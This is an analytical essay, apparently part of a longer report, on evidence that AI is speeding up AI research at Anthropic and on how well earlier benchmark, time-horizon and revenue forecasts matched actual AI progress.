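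METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own capability index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analyzing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. This may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

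This finding depends on benchmarks more than it appears to. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points per year on one index built from test scores, and another reasonable scale could give a different ratio. It is also unclear how far the result applies to complex work without clear answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2.

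Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was able to disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence left out. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since a description of what made research faster might help competitors do the same. But METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

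In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Both "not yet two" and "about two" describe 1.97 accurately, but they give readers very different impressions.

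The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling caused by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

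### Faster research as an early signal

Most measurements in earlier sections describe what a model can already do. The speed of AI research affects how soon the next model arrives and how good it is. If AI raises that speed, test scores will climb faster, and forecasts that extend the old trend will underestimate them. Suppose AGI is four years away at the old pace. If the pace doubles now, AGI is two years away. If the pace doubles again after the first year, AGI is a year and a half away.

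Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace implies a much larger change for researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute grows as before, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. With a as the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms, their pace must rise by a factor of (1 + a)/a. This is 3 if the share was half, and 2.5 if it was two-thirds.
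2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of about 4 to 9 times.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up the faster pace for months therefore takes still more labor, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

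She compares this to a researcher who experiences ten days for every day that passes outside. Such a researcher could achieve more than a team of ten, because team members have to coordinate.

The tenfold figure depends heavily on METR's guess about causes. If AI is responsible for only 80% of the acceleration, and algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress, the first two steps give about 4 instead of 9. Cotra notes that Anthropic employees report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to her own estimate. But the developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

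Whether the acceleration continues depends on a loop in which better models do more research, which produces better models. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he had thought, because models are already better at it than he had realized and are improving faster. He changed his view less on whether progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. A doubling without any apparent shortage of compute counts against the strongest claims that experiments limit progress, but a shortage could still slow research later.

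METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the analysis behind this finding is among the material Anthropic removed. Outsiders therefore can't examine the most important claim for forecasting AGI.

Faster AI research could also be a misleading sign of AGI. Models are strongest at programming and at tasks whose results a computer can score, and AI research involves a lot of both. A system might transform AI research and still be unable to design a bathroom that a client would accept. Such a system would not be AGI, but it could help researchers build AGI sooner. Faster AI research could therefore be an early sign that AGI is approaching, though it is weak evidence that the system responsible is general.

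### Long-open problems in mathematics

Outside benchmarks, open problems in mathematics are also being resolved faster. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a full year was four.

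These problems avoid several faults that auditors find in benchmarks. Their answers could not have leaked, because nobody knew them. Specialists had tried the problems for years, so their difficulty doesn't depend on a test designer's guess. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems and a quarter of human results over the past decade, which doesn't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

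The count is a limited measure because AI companies can choose which problems to attempt and spend as much as they like, and failed attempts usually stay private. A benchmark with fixed problems and a fixed budget, such as FrontierMath Erdős, gives a success rate. Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check a complete proof. In the autumn of 2026, AI was resolving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but it had not yet mastered ordinary office work. The best models still failed every task on Epoch's list when judged by the standard for an employee.

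### What changes first

New abilities appear inside AI companies before the public can measure them. Mowshowitz notes that progress looks about 1.7 times as fast as before based on Anthropic's public models alone, and 1.9 times as fast when recent internal models are included. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz also quotes Peter Wildeford, who says that companies can run their models with far more compute than customers use. Outside observers who rely on released models will therefore see an acceleration late, and later still if companies withhold their best systems for longer.

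Effects on the wider economy come later still, because a firm has to hear about a new ability, trust it, connect it to its own records and reorganize work around it. Revenue is one of the first economic figures to change. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he had data for.

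Growth figures like these can rise without any company speeding up. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold each year, and another earns 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing this fast once it is the larger company. Its revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At 47% per quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year.

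### Whether only economic effects count

Some skeptics would ignore every test score and wait for large economic effects. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took this position in a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "benchmark hacking" and said that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. The case for this view is strong, because developers can tune a model to a test but can't easily fake the output of a whole economy. Many past high scores also changed little, and Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its scores.

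The reply is that growth of 10%, like success on Ben Mann's hiring test, would come too late to serve as a warning. Slow growth before then would not be reassuring either. If AI does most of an office's tasks just below the standard an employer accepts, it may have little effect there one year and a large one the next. Laws, habits and high prices can also delay adoption of a system that is already capable enough.

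Nadella's test would also miss research inside AI companies, which employ too few people to show up in national statistics. A better compromise would be to regularly measure how much AI speeds up research at each leading company, where real effects should appear first. METR has shown that outsiders can do this when a company gives them access. But Anthropic decided what METR could publish, and the public has no comparable outside assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

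## How well earlier forecasts from these measures did

If benchmarks and trends give early warning of AGI, people who used them should have forecast AI progress better than people who didn't. Nobody can check this for AGI itself, but many forecasts of test scores, time horizons and company revenue can now be compared with actual results.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the forecasting company Hypermind ran a contest to predict benchmark scores up to four years ahead. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then 6.9%. The contestants' combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and they didn't expect models to pass 50% until 2025. At the end of June 2022, Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%. On MMLU the forecast was 57.1% and the actual score was 67.5%. The contestants were slightly too optimistic about one test, which used images altered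 to fool a model. They forecast 70.4%, and the actual score was 66.6%.

The forecasters had almost no trend to extend on MATH, which was only a few months old. Minerva's score also came from combining several methods. Google trained it on mathematical text, had it write out its steps, and took the most common answer from many attempts.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Later forecasters had much more data, but most still underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored the previous 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Forecasts by the general public and by superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) were the furthest below the results. AI experts did better but were still too low. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that someone who read a leader's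 "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
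| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. Epoch AI corrected many of the test's problems in June 2026, so the 94% score isn't strictly comparable with his forecast. But models had passed 32% a year earlier than he had forecast.

He gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the older one. He also underrated small gains at the bottom of a scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a model starts with a score of 2% and its odds of solving a problem double every six months, it will score 4% after six months, 14% after 18 months and 57% after three years. A straight line through the first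 two scores would predict only 14% after three years.

Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. A forecaster who had followed the faster trend would have beaten most of the panel, which is some evidence that the trends are useful. The experts' lead over the superforecasters is weaker evidence, because experts also know things that don't appear in any trend.

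### A forecast of 24 hours

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours.

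The forecast depended heavily on the choice of trend. Starting from 4 hours 49 minutes, a doubling time of seven months gives about 16 hours after a year. Later that month, METR (2026) published doubling times of 131 days, which gives 33 hours, and 89 days, which gives over 80.

By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she didn't take the number literally. She was more impressed that, of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people over eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time. She guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if METR could still measure it.

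METR staff made forecasts in an informal poll around the end of 2025, when the longest measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. On average, 12 of them gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. These answers imply a median forecast of about 22 hours, whereas doubling every seven months would have given only about 10 hours. The questions assumed that METR would still be reporting a comparable measure, and respondents thought there was only about a 60% chance of a clear answer.

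Other forecasters expected growth to slow. One argument after METR's January update was that companies had improved their models quickly by scaling up reinforcement learning from a small share of their compute. Once it took up a large share, they would find it harder to keep multiplying it, so doubling times would lengthen during 2026 and return to seven months in 2027.

Cotra's January median looks very accurate against the 27 hours Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, but her March guess looks almost four times too high. The staff poll also did well, since 27 hours falls in its most heavily weighted range. At the current rate, the record could still pass 32 hours before the year ends. There is no sign yet of the predicted slowdown, although the part of that forecast about 2027 can't be judged yet.

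But METR had changed the tasks by then, adding much longer ones, according to Newsroom America. The old and new results don't fit together well, because 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would have become about 68 hours nine months later. Either Opus 4.6's 12 hours was too high or the new tasks are harder for their length. If the new tasks are harder, Cotra's March guess may have been closer for the tasks she had in mind than 27 hours suggests. The old tasks can't show which explanation is right, since METR considered them unreliable above 16 hours.

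Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. If they are as large here as ErnestScribbler thought possible for the earlier tasks, the true value could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, a wider range than Cotra's 20th to 80th percentiles.

Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to score. The record in January was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169 by December. GPT-6 Astra reached 169 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, so progress ran about four months ahead of her forecast. Epoch AI's change of method had too small an effect to explain the difference.

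### Misses in both directions

A well-measured trend can still break soon after someone uses it to make a forecast. One research team measured the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the team gave a median forecast that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Only months after the last data point, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

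Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments that larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's time horizon that month was 2 hours 17 minutes. Cotra's December 2024 predictions for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. But she predicted revenue of $17 billion a year for the leading companies, far below the actual figure of about $30.5 billion.

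This record therefore doesn't establish that forecasts will always be too low. The five rows in Todd's table are not independent tests, because the same few models and the same acceleration after 2024 drove all of them. Counted generously, there might be three separate surprises: the mathematics scores of 2022, the reasoning models of late 2024, and the faster progress of 2026. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, three in a row would be too low one time in eight.

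### What a score will mean

A forecaster can predict a score accurately and still be wrong about what AI with that score can do. Mathematics is the clearest example. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. But OpenAI's internal model found its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026.

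Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. He underestimated how fast FrontierMath scores would rise. He also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, so he would have been too pessimistic even if he had forecast the scores perfectly.

Cotra made only the second kind of error. In January she estimated that an index score of 169 would correspond to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, but guessed that the actual result would be nearer 80%. Models reached 94%, which was fairly close. But she also predicted that AI probably couldn't write a paper from scratch for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of 2026. She expected about four in five predictions of this kind to be right, and the autumn's AI proofs suggest that this one was wrong.

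The same time horizon can understate what AI can do in one part of programming and greatly overstate it in another. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports an earlier expectation that horizons on easily checked software tasks would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. They turned out to be about 20 times as long, and the paper describes well over 100 times as plausible. But horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are shorter than on METR's. Naam calculates that the 80% horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, were more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work.

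The time horizon may also stop being a useful measure as it grows. Cotra points out that people usually divide a project of many months into smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some agents might manage much larger projects by splitting them up and assigning the parts to others. She doubts that this would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on. But if it worked for many software projects, an 80-hour horizon would have much larger effects than one would expect from its length.

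Forecasters have done better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Many of them had underestimated the test scores, but someone who corrected those forecasts and raised the economic ones to match would have been less accurate overall.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, regularly revises its forecasts and grades its old ones. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

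The scenario's forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research was much less accurate. At the time of the grading, the project estimated that the speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that date. The overall grade doesn't show this, even though the scenario's later events depend on the speed-up.

The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to forecast when a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead saw "huge weaknesses" in the method (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They didn't know how long a time horizon would be needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed about how much faster than exponentially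 time horizons would grow, which could change the date enormously. The project added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and came to prefer those based on the speedup.

In November the forecast dates moved much further. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

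The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI alone has made progress there 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

They then estimated the date for a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

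| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending recent progress in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that employees report | mid-2028 |

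Only one of these methods names a benchmark index, but benchmarks affect the forecasts more than that suggests. The project's figure of 1.7 results from crediting AI with 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's own capability index. With METR's lower figure for all developers' models, the same calculation gives only about 1.3, and the surprise that moved the forecasts would be much smaller.

The methods' agreement is also weaker support than it looks, because several of them rely on the same reports from Anthropic and its staff. But others can soon test some of the project's forecasts, since its model's earliest median date is less than three months away.
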